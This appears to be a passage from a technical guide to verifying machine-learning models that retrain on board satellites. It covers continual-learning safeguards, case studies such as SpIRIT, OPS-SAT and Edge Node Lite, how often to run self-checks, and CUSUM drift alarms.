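Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, describe a design of the first kind for the US Navy, which wants software that tracks aircraft on a ship's deck. Each network has two sets of weights. One set trains on new data while the other, the reserved set, changes only by replacement. The new weights replace the reserved ones under three conditions:

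- A human supervisor approves, unless the operators have switched this requirement off.
- The new weights meet the safety and performance standards.
- The old weights fail those standards, or they perform worse than the new ones and the operators have told the system to maximise performance.

The last condition is useful on a satellite because it prevents unnecessary changes. A filter that still meets its limits stays in place unless the team has decided that a small gain is worth the risk of a new version.

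Goodman and colleagues tested the design in simulation on gradually rotating images of handwritten digits. A network trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees correctly identified 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining helped when the rotation changed slowly but made little difference when it changed quickly. Training a copy is therefore better suited to a cloud filter, which can usually wait a day for an improved version, than to a controller whose wheel has just failed.

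The satellite has to promote exactly the file it tested. If training continues during the test, the latest weights are untested, even though they may perform better on the training pictures. The software should save a copy of the weights, calculate its checksum, test the copy and promote only a file with that checksum. Each tested copy counts as another candidate when the team works out how many test cases the check needs.

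Most of the procedure for updates from Earth still applies. The main disadvantage of training on board is that nobody has computed known answers for the new weights. If only the last layer has changed, the satellite can send it down, since it takes up just a few kilobytes. Engineers can then add it to their copy of the other layers and run the complete reference set on Earth to compute the known answers. This delays promotion by at least one contact.

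The team can also test the training program. Before launch, engineers train the original model on a few stored pictures in a fixed order and record the resulting weights. The satellite repeats this training in orbit and compares its weights with the recorded ones, allowing for rounding errors. A mismatch would reveal a fault in the training software or the processor before the satellite trained on anything new.

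### Letting the model in service keep learning

Limiting how far training can change a model can allow one test to cover many versions. Suppose the cloud filter retrains only its last layer, and the software keeps the weights close enough to the last tested version that no picture's log-odds score can move by more than 0.5. Then only pictures that the tested version rates between 38% and 62% cloudy can cross the 50% threshold.

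The team can therefore require a margin, with every test picture falling on the correct side of that range. All versions within the limit will then classify those pictures correctly. When the weights reach the limit, training has to pause until the satellite has tested a new version. The guarantee covers only the pictures in the test. A filter that puts many pictures close to the threshold will never pass.

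An attitude controller has more reason to learn in flight, because a change in the spacecraft can immediately make its old settings wrong. Aircraft designers have dealt with the same problem for decades.

#### The X-15 and the F-15

NASA's X-15 rocket plane flew from dense air to the edge of space and back. Its control surfaces had a strong effect in dense air but little in thin air, so the right control gain changed during the flight. The third X-15 had an adaptive system that raised the gain until the surfaces began to oscillate slightly, then lowered it.

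The system had worked on dozens of flights before 15 November 1967. That day, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the controls. The plane drifted off its heading and went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin, but the control system then began a sustained oscillation that kept it from lowering the gain as the air thickened. The pitching grew until the plane broke up, killing Adams.

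The adaptive system's failure made recovery impossible, though it was not the only cause. The system adjusted itself using the oscillations its own commands produced, and these were no longer reliable evidence once the commands had pushed the controls to their limits. Earlier flights had not tested it in a dive after a spin.

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that adjusted the controls in flight. Engineers simulated damage by freezing one horizontal tail surface, and pilots flew in formation with the adaptation on and off. The network generally improved the plane's response in pitch, but it also made the plane prone to rolling oscillations that the pilot's corrections sustained. Averaging the results for pitch and roll could have hidden this problem. The pilot could switch the adaptation off, which is equivalent to a rollback.

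#### A learning controller for OPS-SAT

Airbus designed a spacecraft controller called HOPAS that learns during the mission. It adds a neural network's corrections to the commands of a conventional controller, so the spacecraft can point before the network is trained. The network tries random variations and keeps those that score best for pointing.

*Enabling AI-in-the-Loop AOCS Algorithms on In-Flight Hardware* (Carrillo Barrenechea, Karsli Terjan and colleagues, 2023) describes a process in which the conventional controller first works alone, then the network learns, and finally the network is frozen. In a simulation of ESA's OPS-SAT, pointing was erratic while the network was learning because it was experimenting. After about 150 hours of learning, the frozen network reduced the average pointing error by 0.0116 degrees compared with the conventional controller. The team says learning could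 take less than a day with other settings. Once frozen, the network can be tested in the usual way because there is again only one version to examine, but the spacecraft has to tolerate worse pointing until then.

In orbit, the team first tested the connection to the satellite's attitude system, then turned the satellite with preset wheel commands. They planned to let the conventional controller steer next and then add the network, but they had tried neither step in orbit by the time of the 2023 account. The software needed new attitude readings twice a second. Most requests took less than half a second, but 17% took more than two seconds and one took 13 seconds. The preset wheel commands exposed a reversed sign, the same kind of mistake that destroyed Hitomi.

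ESA's *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (2022) reports that the network was not tested because of implementation and schedule problems, including corrupted files on the satellite. The flight therefore provides no evidence about learning in service. It does provide evidence about the staged approach to testing, which found two serious faults before any learning began.

### Forgetting, wrong labels and self-selected data

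Training can make a model worse even if the program runs perfectly, and each cause needs its own test.

#### Forgetting

A model that trains only on new data may lose abilities it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a simple cloud filter calculates its score as 4 times a picture's brightness, minus 2. A cloud with brightness 0.9 scores 1.6, or an 83% chance of cloud. Clear snow with brightness 0.8 scores 1.2, or 77%, so the filter wrongly calls it cloud. The satellite then spends a month over snow and trains on those pictures, all correctly labelled clear. If training reduces the 4 to 2, snow scores −0.4, or 40%, and the filter correctly calls it clear. But the cloud now scores −0.2, or 45%, so the filter calls it clear as well.

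Every label in this example was correct, and a test on that month's pictures would show a large improvement. The reference set has to include pictures of conditions the filter handled before, in other regions and seasons. Goodman and colleagues keep such a test set on board for the same reason.

One way to prevent forgetting is replay, which mixes some old examples with the new ones. *Advancing spacecraft health monitoring and control with AI through continual learning* (De Canio, Semola and De Caro, 2025) tested replay on Earth with recorded data from an ESA mission. The models predicted the spacecraft's future sensor readings. Each month, the researchers trained the models on three weeks of new data and tested them on the fourth week.

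| Training data for each update | Mean squared error, 5 channels | Mean squared error, 42 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Current month only | 0.390 | 1.185 |
| Current month plus a 10% sample of old data | 0.092 | 0.297 |
| Current month plus all old data | 0.102 | 0.298 |

Training on the current month alone made the errors about four times as large as training on all the data. Some of that gap may come from having less data rather than from forgetting, since the experiment did not separate the two. Replay removed the gap and used about 72% less memory than keeping all the data. On a third group of 56 channels, replay did slightly worse than full retraining, with an error of 0.328 against 0.277.

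Replay takes very little storage if only the last layer trains. The satellite can then save the list of numbers that the earlier layers calculate from each picture, instead of the picture itself. A list of 128 numbers takes 512 bytes, so 1,000 old examples need half a megabyte, compared with 2.1 gigabytes for the imaginary mission's full pictures. The saved lists become useless if anyone changes the earlier layers.

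#### Wrong labels

Small training sets are sensitive to labelling mistakes. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 65% chance of at least one mistake in ten labels. The reference set should reveal the damage, but only if its labels come from a different source. Suppose a weather service misses thin cloud, and the team uses its data to label both the training set and the reference set. The filter would learn to ignore thin cloud, and its score on the reference set would go up.

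A model is the worst source of labels for its own training. Goodman and colleagues list mislabelling among the risks of continual learning, and their design adds pictures to the networks' training data once the networks have classified them confidently. If a filter classifies clear snow as cloud with 99% confidence, training on that label will increase its confidence in the error.

A controller that learns by trial and error has a similar problem, because it learns from a score instead of a label. On OPS-SAT, HOPAS could have received the same old attitude reading several times in a row and used it to score new commands. The team therefore gave repeated readings a score of zero and averaged each trial's score over the valid readings.

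In *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites*, Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues (2023) suggest more independent sources of labels. An instrument can carry a sample with known properties, a satellite can photograph a place whose condition is already known, or a second satellite with better instruments can supply labels.

#### Self-selected data

A filter that trains on the pictures it kept never learns from the ones it wrongly rejected. If clear snow makes up 2% of the imaginary mission's pictures and the filter rejects all of it, the random 1% sample of rejected pictures will contain one clear snow picture for every 5,000 pictures taken. The mission would have to take about 145,000 pictures to collect the 29 needed to verify 90% accuracy on snow.

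Training on board makes this easier to fix, because pictures can train the filter without using any downlink. The satellite can keep every rejected picture for a few days, until labels arrive from Earth, and then delete it, so the limit is storage. The team should also choose some training pictures at random, since a rule that picks the most useful ones may itself be biased, as SpIRIT's was.

### OPS-SAT and the D-Orbit experiment

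ESA credits OPS-SAT with the first successful retraining of an onboard AI model on live flight data. Labrèche's *OPS-SAT OrbitAI* describes an experiment in which the satellite trained models to detect when sunlight threatened its camera lens. One model reached an F1 score of 95% and a balanced accuracy of 89%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two classes, so guessing gives 50% however common each class is. These figures imply that the model recognised its target class more reliably than the other.

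Růžička and colleagues trained a cloud detector on D-Orbit's ION SCV004 satellite after uploading the software in autumn 2022. A network trained on the ground reduced each small image to 128 numbers, and the satellite trained one layer of 129 values that took those numbers as input. According to the University of Oxford's *Researchers successfully train a machine learning model in outer space*, training took about a second and a half. The trained detector had an F1 score of 0.956.

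The 1,305 training pictures and the test pictures all came from Sentinel-2 and were already labelled. The experiment therefore showed that the satellite's computer could train a model quickly, but not that training could adapt a model to the satellite's own camera. The researchers call cloud detection a demonstration task and say they were mostly interested in the timing.

### SpIRIT's ten labels

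SpIRIT went further by training on images from its own camera. Its cloud detector, trained before launch on 76,800 Sentinel-2 images, worked badly in orbit. Joukhadar and colleagues collected 128 images in flight but could not send them all to Earth, so they labelled most without seeing them.

For each picture, the satellite sent the time, the location and the model's score. The team looked up the cloud cover at 36 points in a surrounding square, two degrees on each side, in a database of past weather. If the average was above 20%, the picture counted as cloudy. But if the values varied too much, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points or more, the satellite sent a thumbnail and a person decided. Weather data supplied 101 labels and people supplied 27. The model's mistakes could not affect the labels, because it played no part in producing them.

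#### How the training pictures were chosen

SpIRIT could train on only ten pictures at a time. The team first adjusted how the model's scores were converted to probabilities, which changed two numbers and the decision threshold but none of the weights. They then picked the ten pictures on which the adjusted probability differed most from the cloud cover in the weather data. The model had called all ten cloudy, but they were clear.

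The adjusted probabilities seem to have clustered around 0.7 whatever the picture showed, which made this result almost inevitable. A completely clear picture then differs from the weather data by 0.7 and a completely cloudy one by only 0.3, so clear pictures rank highest. A quota of five clear and five cloudy pictures would have prevented this.

The team sent up labels for the ten pictures, and the satellite used them to retrain only the model's last layer, going through the pictures five times. The team planned to test the new version on the other 118 pictures in batches of 20, but faults ended the mission after the first batch.

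#### What the 20 test pictures show

| Version | Right on 17 cloudy pictures | Right on 3 clear pictures | Total right | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.100 | 20% |
| Old model, adjusted probabilities | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0.538 | 37% |
| New model | 17 | 2 | 19 | 0.971 | 83% |
| Always answer "cloudy" | 17 | 0 | 17 | 0.919 | 50% |

The rise from 2 correct answers to 19 is far too large to be luck, but a program that ignored the pictures and always answered "cloudy" would have got 17 right. That program would have corrected 16 of the old model's errors and made one new error, giving a *p*-value of about 0.0003 on McNemar's test. A candidate can therefore pass a strict comparison with the model in service without having learned to recognise anything, so the acceptance test should also compare it with the best constant answer.

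The new model did better than a constant answer of "cloudy" on only two pictures, both clear. Two wins out of two give a *p*-value of 0.5, so this test can't distinguish the new model from one that calls everything cloudy. The new model was right on two of three clear pictures, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%, at 95% confidence. The test therefore gives the least information about the filter's most serious mistake, deleting a clear picture.

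Joukhadar and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that results for clear pictures are especially uncertain. They also found that F1 stayed above 0.90 at decision thresholds from 0.01 to 0.97. This is weaker support than it seems, because always answering "cloudy" also gives an F1 above 0.90.

The labels are also uncertain. The new model's one error was a picture that it rated almost certainly cloudy, although the weather data gave an average cloud cover of 0.4%. The labelling rule never triggers a thumbnail request at an average that low, so nobody looked at the picture. Either the model or the weather database could be wrong. Another of the three clear pictures had 19.8% cloud cover in the weather data, just under the 20% limit.

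The old model may also have scored low on these 20 pictures partly by chance. Its AUROC on them was 0.284, so it usually rated clear pictures as cloudier than cloudy ones. On a larger set its AUROC was 0.555, slightly better than guessing. The new model scored 0.794 on the 20 pictures, and the reported gain of 0.510 therefore probably overstates the improvement. The paper describes the larger set as all 128 pictures, but its percentages fit 98 pictures, 65 cloudy and 33 clear.

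#### An unexplained change of direction

All ten training pictures were clear, so training should have lowered the cloud score, at least for similar pictures. Instead, the number of "cloudy" answers in the test rose from 3 to 18. Joukhadar and colleagues do not explain this.

Training on clear pictures lowers a last-layer weight if the number it multiplies is positive for those pictures, and raises it if the number is negative. If many of these numbers have the opposite sign for cloudy pictures, the cloudy pictures' scores will go up, which would be a real improvement.

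The label for "cloudy" may also have been mixed up with the label for "clear". Training on ten clear pictures labelled as cloudy would push the model towards answering "cloudy", and in a test with 17 cloudy pictures the mistake would look like a success. However, the model's probability of "cloudy" for one clear picture fell from 0.552 to 0.324, which corrected the answer and counts against a simple mix-up.

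Running the new model on its ten training pictures would have helped decide between these explanations. A model that had learned from the labels as intended should call most of those pictures clear. This check takes 15 seconds at the imaginary mission's speed and belongs at the start of any test after training. Failing it would mean something had gone wrong in training, though the check can't show that the model works on new pictures.

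The change was also large, even though it was confined to the last layer. For one cloudy picture, the probability rose from 0.456 to 1.000 (rounded), so the score moved from about −0.2 to at least 7.6. A limit of 0.5 on how far the score could move would have stopped the training long before this, whether the change was harmful or helpful.

A test of the same size with ten clear and ten cloudy pictures would have been much better. Always answering "cloudy" would then have scored 50%, and the test would have included more than three times as many clear pictures.

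### Edge Node Lite's Moon tracking

Edge Node Lite used its retrained model to steer. The model marked which parts of a thermal picture showed the Moon, the software estimated the Moon's centre, and the attitude system turned the spacecraft towards it. The team sent up 172 kilobytes of labels for 40 pictures, instead of the 6.5 megabytes that new weights would have taken.

The trained model scored above 0.9 on mean intersection over union. For each class, this measure divides the area where the prediction and the label overlap by the total area they cover together. It then averages the results for the two classes, the Moon and the background. A perfect match gives 1. The background is usually large and easy, so a score of 0.9 could mean almost 1.0 for the background and 0.8 for the Moon. A Moon 40 pixels wide would score 0.8 if the model placed it 3.5 pixels off centre.

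That is accurate enough for pointing, but the evidence is thin because the test set had only eight pictures. The team used 75% of its 40 pictures for training, 5% for validation and 20% for testing.

The first tracking run, in November 2025, crashed. In the second, on 10 December, the Kalman filter that smooths the Moon's estimated position diverged from the measurements. The team retrained the model on 15 December and used the resulting weights for all five runs in January.

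| Run | Pictures per second | Pictures waiting in the buffer | Control gain | Mean error in the first three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January | 1 | 4 | 2 | 199.7 pixels |
| 9 January | 1 | 1 | 2 | 579.8 pixels |
| 10 January | 2 | 1 | 1 | 176.8 pixels |
| 26 January | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 pixels |
| 30 January | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 13.5 pixels |

The model was the same throughout, but the error fell from 579.8 pixels to 7.4 in two runs. The team attributes the early oscillations largely to the control gain and delays in the loop. They changed several settings at once, including a smoothing filter switched on for the 10 January run and off afterwards, so it's impossible to tell from the flights how much each change contributed.

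A simplified calculation shows why gain and delay have to be tested together. Suppose the software corrects the pointing once per picture, but each picture is one step old. With a gain of 1 and an initial error of 10 pixels, the errors are 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. With a gain of 0.5, they are 10, 10, 5, 0, −2.5, −2.5, −1.25 and shrink toward zero. Without the delay, a gain of 1 would remove the error in one step, so a controller can pass a simulation that uses pictures without the delay and still oscillate in flight.

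The error of 579.8 pixels also shows that, in some of the early runs, the software did not check whether the Moon's estimated position was inside the picture. The pictures are 640 by 512 pixels, so no point in them is more than about 410 pixels from the centre, but the Kalman filter had placed the Moon far outside the frame. A rule rejecting any position outside the picture would have caught the error, whichever weights were in use.

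A new model should therefore first steer a simulated spacecraft with realistic delays, and then the real one at a low gain. The team also needs a measure of success that doesn't depend on the model. The errors in the table are distances from the centre of the picture to where the software placed the Moon, so they would still have been small if the model had mistaken a bright streak for the Moon and centred the camera on that. Lupu and colleagues' thermal pictures from the 30 January run rule out this mistake for that run, because they show the Moon itself moving towards the centre.

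## Deciding when checks run

A fault that appears just after a self-check stays undetected until the next one. More frequent checks shorten that delay, but each one interrupts the satellite's work.

### The best interval

Suppose the imaginary mission checks its cloud filter every τ days, and a fault is equally likely to begin at any moment between two checks. The fault stays hidden until the next check, which is between 0 and τ days away, or τ/2 days on average.

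Let *C* be the observing time lost to one check, λ the number of new faults per day, and *L* the observing time lost each day that a fault stays hidden. Checking costs *C*/τ per day. New faults arrive at a rate of λ per day and each costs *L* × τ/2, so the total cost per day is

*C*/τ + λ*L*τ/2

The total is lowest where its derivative, −*C*/τ² + λ*L*/2, equals zero, which gives

τ = √(2*C*/λ*L*)

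Suppose a check takes 20 minutes away from observing, including the time to load files and cool down. A fault begins every 100 days on average, so λ is 0.01 per day, and a hidden fault wastes 500 minutes of observing a day. The best interval between checks is then √(40/5), or about 2.8 days.

| Days between checks | Minutes a day lost to checks | Minutes a day lost to hidden faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
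| 1 | 20.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| 2.8 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 7 | 2.9 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 27.0 |

The total changes little near the best interval, which helps because nobody knows the fault rate accurately before the flight. If the true rate is four times the estimate, the chosen interval will be twice as long as it should be, but the total will be only 25% above the minimum.

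#### Assumptions

*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, derives the same interval. It assumes that each check finds any fault present, that repair is immediate, and that checks take negligible time and do not affect the fault rate. The square-root formula also requires a constant fault rate and an interval much shorter than the average time between faults. In this example, the chapter's exact equation for a constant rate gives an interval only about 20 minutes shorter, so the approximation is close enough.

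Immediate repair is less realistic. If the satellite has to wait a day for a contact before anyone can restore the filter, it loses another 500 minutes per fault, or 5 minutes a day on average. This loss is the same for every check interval, so it does not change which is best. Automatic rollback would avoid most of it.

The loss must also grow steadily while the fault is hidden. This is roughly true of a faulty cloud filter, which spoils about as many pictures on the second day as on the first, but not of an attitude controller that could lose the spacecraft in one bad turn. No practical interval between checks would be short enough to prevent that, so the controller also needs runtime assurance.

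#### Changing fault rates and cheaper tests

The best interval between checks changes with the fault rate. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* treats checks as a continuous stream whose density can vary over time. The resulting rule makes the frequency of checks proportional to the square root of the current fault rate. If a solar storm makes faults 100 times as likely, the satellite should check ten times as often, or about every seven hours instead of every 2.8 days.

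The rule also applies to parts that wear out. *Inspection Policies* works through the example of a part whose failure rate rises in proportion to its age. If its time units are days, the best schedule puts the first check at day 206 and the next three after gaps of 102, 85 and 75 days.

The layers of a self-check can have different intervals too. Checking the files and running ten known-answer tests takes about half a minute. If these tests can detect a fifth of the faults, or 0.002 a day, the formula gives an interval of one day. A full 20-minute check every 3.2 days is best for the other 0.008 faults a day.

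When checks rotate through a test set, each item is tested less often than the checks run. The imaginary mission uses a different third of its 300 ordinary pictures in each check. With a check every 2.8 days, a fault that affects only one of those pictures will stay hidden for up to 8.5 days, and for 4.2 days on average.

### Faults that the checks miss

Suppose the checks can detect a share *c* of all faults. Those faults stay hidden for τ/2 on average. The others stay hidden from the day they begin until the end of the mission, which is *T*/2 on average for a mission of *T* days. The system's average unavailability, the fraction of the mission it spends with a hidden fault, is therefore about

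*c*λτ/2 + (1 − *c*)λ*T*/2

For a mission of 1,000 days with 0.001 faults a day, a check every ten days and 90% coverage, the detectable faults contribute 0.0045. The undetectable tenth contribute 0.05, eleven times as much. Together they amount to about 54 days with a hidden fault. (The formula assumes that faults are rare. An exact calculation gives 0.048 instead of 0.05.)

| Change to the checks | Detectable faults | Undetectable faults | Days with a hidden fault |
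|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0045 | 0.05 | 54.5 |
| Check every day | 0.00045 | 0.05 | 50.5 |
| Raise coverage to 95% | 0.00475 | 0.025 | 29.8 |

Running checks ten times as often saves four days, while detecting half of the previously missed faults saves almost 25 days. A team with spare computing time should therefore add a new kind of test, such as one that uses recent labelled pictures, before running existing tests more often.

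The formula comes from industrial safety equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing* replaces *T* with the time between complete overhauls. Satellites rarely get an overhaul, so the version in Control Global's *SIS*, which uses the whole mission time, fits better. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, applies the calculation to a shutdown valve that engineers test fully every four years. The valve's average chance of failing when needed is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months reduces this to 0.015, but even near-constant partial testing could not bring it below 0.014.

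#### Estimating coverage

A team can estimate coverage by occasionally running a much more thorough test and counting what the routine checks missed. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, did this for oxygen sensors that had a partial test every three months and a full test every year. The partial tests found 16 failures, or 31% of the total, and the full tests found the other 35. But each full test also found failures from the last three months that a partial test could have detected. Correcting for this raises the estimated coverage to 42%.

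For a cloud filter, the thorough test could use a large random sample of recent pictures that people on Earth label. It would show whether the small reference set missed a fault, but not how many faults both tests missed.

Brissaud and colleagues also moved the three partial tests from months 3, 6 and 9 to months 4.8, 7.8 and 10.1. This reduced the average chance of system failure by about 10% without adding a test. The gain depends on redundancy, because six sensors that back one another up are most likely to have all failed late in the year, after hidden faults have accumulated. Equal intervals are best for a single computer with a constant fault rate.

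#### Functions the spacecraft seldom uses

A hidden fault in an emergency mode does no harm until the spacecraft enters that mode. HSE's rule of thumb is that the number of demands per year multiplied by the test interval in years should be much less than 1. If a satellite enters safe mode about once a year, checking the safe mode's settings monthly gives 1/12, which is reasonable.

When tests are only partial, HSE applies the rule to the interval between full tests. For a five-year mission that never fully tests safe mode, the result is 5, so the spacecraft will probably need the mode several times before anyone has fully tested it. A thorough simulation on Earth, using settings read back from the spacecraft, is the best substitute.

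### Events that call for a check

Some faults are much more likely after a particular event, so waiting for the next scheduled check makes little sense.

| Event | What may have changed | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Update to weights, prompt or settings | Any of the model's answers | The new version's known answers, then a comparison with the old version |
| Restart | The weights in working memory; settings that return to default values | Checksum of the loaded weights, comparison of settings with the intended ones, known answers |
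| Leaving safe mode | Settings altered during recovery; the original fault may remain | Settings, agreement between star tracker and sun sensor, then closed-loop simulation before the controller regains the wheels |
| Radiation storm | Memory and circuits | More frequent scrubbing during the storm; afterwards, every file and the pictures designed to expose hardware faults |
| Sensor change, such as a new exposure time or a dead row of pixels | The incoming pictures | A closed-shutter frame, a known target and newly labelled pictures |
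| New season or region | The scenery | Labelled pictures of that scenery |
| Approaching critical manoeuvre | Wheels, sensors and settings since the last simulation | Closed-loop simulation of that manoeuvre with current values |

Operators can use the calendar and the orbit to predict when the satellite will see a new season or region. They can suspend deletion before then and resume it once the filter has passed a test on labelled pictures of the unfamiliar scenery.

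A restart may clear a temporary fault along with the evidence of it. If the computer is still responding, it should save its error log and a checksum of the weights in memory before it restarts. The software also needs a limit on repeated checks, because a computer that restarts every ten minutes could drain the battery by testing itself each time. After a third restart in one day, for example, the software could leave the model off and wait for instructions.

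Repeating the routine check before a critical manoeuvre achieves little. In the 1,000-day mission with 90% coverage, if the manoeuvre comes on day 500, ten days after the last check, the chance of a hidden fault that the routine check can detect is about 0.9%. The chance of one that it cannot detect is about 5%, and another routine check would not change that. Simulating the manoeuvre is more useful because it may reveal some of the faults that the routine check cannot detect.

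A check triggered by an event can reset the timer for the layers it covers, but not for the others. If a satellite runs only its known-answer tests after each restart, the reference set check should stay on its original schedule.

### Drift alarms

Gradual changes have no single event to trigger a check, so software can monitor a number the filter already produces, such as the share of pictures it rejects each day, and start a check when that number shifts. One of the simplest ways to detect a shift is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which E. S. Page published in 1954.

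Suppose the filter normally rejects 60% of a day's pictures, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The team wants to detect a rise of 5 points. It sets an allowance of half that rise, 2.5 points, and an alarm threshold of 25 points. The software then does the following each day:

1. Subtract 62.5 (the normal 60 plus the allowance) from the percentage rejected.
2. Add the result to a running sum, which starts at zero.
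3. If the sum is negative, set it back to zero.
4. If the sum exceeds 25, raise an alarm.

In symbols, the sum on day *t* is *S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 62.5), where *x*ₜ is that day's percentage. In this example, the filter starts to misclassify snow as cloud on day 4.

| Day | Rejected | Minus 62.5 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 64% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 61% | −1.5 | 0 |
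| 4 | 67% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 70% | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 64% | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 7 | 69% | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 68% | 5.5 | 25.5, alarm |

The alarm comes on the fifth day of the fault. A simpler rule that triggers only when a single reading is three standard deviations from normal, here 75%, would not yet have raised an alarm. A second sum, which adds 57.5 minus the day's percentage, detects a fall in the same way. The team needs both sums because a faulty filter may also let too much cloud through.

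#### False alarms and delay

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of readings before an alarm for a two-sided CUSUM with these proportions.

| Change in the average | CUSUM | Three-standard-deviation rule |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the alarm is false | 465 | 370 |
| 2.5 points | 38 | 155 |
| 5 points | 10 | 44 |
| 15 points | 2.6 | 2.0 |

With one reading a day, CUSUM would raise a false alarm about every 15 months and take ten days to detect a 5-point change. The simpler rule is slightly faster for very large changes, so people often run both, according to the chapter.

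Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives a lower bound of e^*h* on the average number of readings before a false alarm, where *h* is the threshold on a suitable scale. For normally distributed readings and the allowance used here, that scale is standard deviations. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 raises the bound for each sum from 148 readings to 403. It delays detection of a 5-point change by only about two days, because after such a change the sum grows by half a standard deviation a day on average.

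The alarm should be more sensitive after an update or repair, when a fault is more likely. The textbook describes a headstart, in which both sums begin at half the threshold instead of zero. This shortens the average delay in detecting a 5-point change from 10.4 readings to 6.4, but false alarms come slightly more often, every 430 readings instead of every 465.

These figures depend on knowing the normal average. If the true average is 62.5% and the team enters 60%, a healthy filter will set off an alarm about every 38 days. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests a CUSUM alarm on simulated medical data, estimates the normal level from eight windows of readings. Eight independent daily readings would leave the filter's average uncertain by about a third of a standard deviation, so the team should collect at least several weeks of flight data. The figures also assume that daily readings are independent,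 but cloudy weather often lasts for days, which makes false alarms more common.

CUSUM can also monitor whether answers are right or wrong when labels are available. In simulations from *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012), it took about 59 cases on average to detect a rise in the error rate from 20% to 30%, and 26 to detect a rise to 40%. When CUSUM was set up with the wrong starting rate, it took 487 cases to detect a rise from 30% to 40%.

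#### Small batches and real changes in the weather

Other detectors compare a whole batch of recent inputs with older ones. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five of them once a day for 30 days on census records that had not drifted. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts values into ten ranges and compares the share in each. It raised false alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 29 days with 100, and on fewer than two days with 200.

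Chance explains most of this. With *n* records and ten ranges, random variation alone produces an average index of about 9/*n*. For 50 records that is 0.18, close to the usual alarm level of 0.2, and Singh's software checked many columns of data every day. A satellite that can examine only a few dozen pictures a day should therefore combine several days of pictures before it uses this index. A detector with few false alarms may be no better, since another of the five raised very few but missed nearly all the drift Singh introduced.

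Limited onboard computing restricts the monitor as much as the model, so *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares detectors by speed as well as accuracy. CUSUM needs only a few additions and comparisons per reading, and stores two numbers.

A detector that monitors only the share of rejected pictures cannot distinguish a failing filter from a cloudy month. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses a classifier's predictions to detect a change in how common each class is. Its method assumes that each class still looks the same, so an alarm is a sign of more cloud, not of a worse filter. The team can remove much of the weather's effect by monitoring the difference between the share of pictures the filter rejects and the cloud cover in a weather database.

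An alarm should therefore trigger a check, not an automatic rollback. The satellite can meanwhile keep more of the rejected pictures, as Geng and colleagues propose, so that people can label them.

### Fitting checks around other work

Hobbs and colleagues note that opportunities for tests in flight are inherently limited. Wang describes a standard way to schedule satellite work, in which each task has a permitted time window, a value, and the amounts of computing, energy, storage and communication it needs. Wang also describes contact plans, which list the start, end, capacity and delay of each future radio link. A self-check can go into the same schedule as observations and transmissions.

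#### An Earth satellite

A satellite in low orbit typically circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and may spend 35 of them in shadow. An ordinary camera can photograph little there, so running an eight-minute check in shadow takes away almost no observing time. If the observing time lost to each check falls from 20 minutes to 2, the best interval between checks falls from 2.8 days to about 21 hours. But the solar panels produce nothing in shadow, so the software should start the check only if the battery can supply the 0.9 watt-hours it needs and still meet every other need until sunrise.

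The check should finish shortly before a contact so that the satellite can send the scores and a few thumbnails straight away and receive labels at a later contact. The check should not run during a contact if the radio and the AI processor together would draw too much power.

Testing only in shadow would not meet Rausand and Lundteigen's definition of a perfect test, which requires the same conditions as real use. The filter does its real work in sunlight, when the computer may be hotter. Perhaps one check in five should run on the day side, straight after a long series of pictures.

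Urgent observations will sometimes displace a check. If each check uses the original 20 minutes, checking every 4 days adds less than a minute a day to the total, but checking every 10 days nearly doubles it. A sensible rule is to let other work postpone a check until four days after the last one, then give the check priority over everything except emergencies. Without such a limit, a busy satellite could postpone its checks indefinitely.

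Some satellites cannot complete a check in one session. SpIRIT is limited to 20 pictures per run, so a check with 200 pictures would take ten runs. At one run a day, each picture would be used only once every ten days, so the pictures most likely to reveal a serious fault should be in every run.

#### A deep-space probe

A probe may travel for years with its camera off before a flyby that lasts a few hours. During the journey, a hidden fault in the picture-sorting model does no harm, so *L* is zero and under the interval formula the team would never run a check. But the team needs to find the fault early enough to repair it before the flyby.

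The team therefore has to plan backwards from the flyby. At Jupiter, a radio signal takes roughly 33 to 54 minutes to reach Earth, and the probe may have only one or two contacts a week. An illustrative schedule might look like this:

| Time before flyby | Check | Response still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | All layers, new pictures of star fields, and a simulation of the flyby | Retrain on Earth, test the new model, send it and check it in flight |
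| 6 weeks | All layers, with the final settings | Send a replacement that the team has already tested |
| 1 week | Files, known answers and another simulation of the flyby | Return to an older version |
| 1 hour | Files and known answers | The probe switches to a conventional program by itself |

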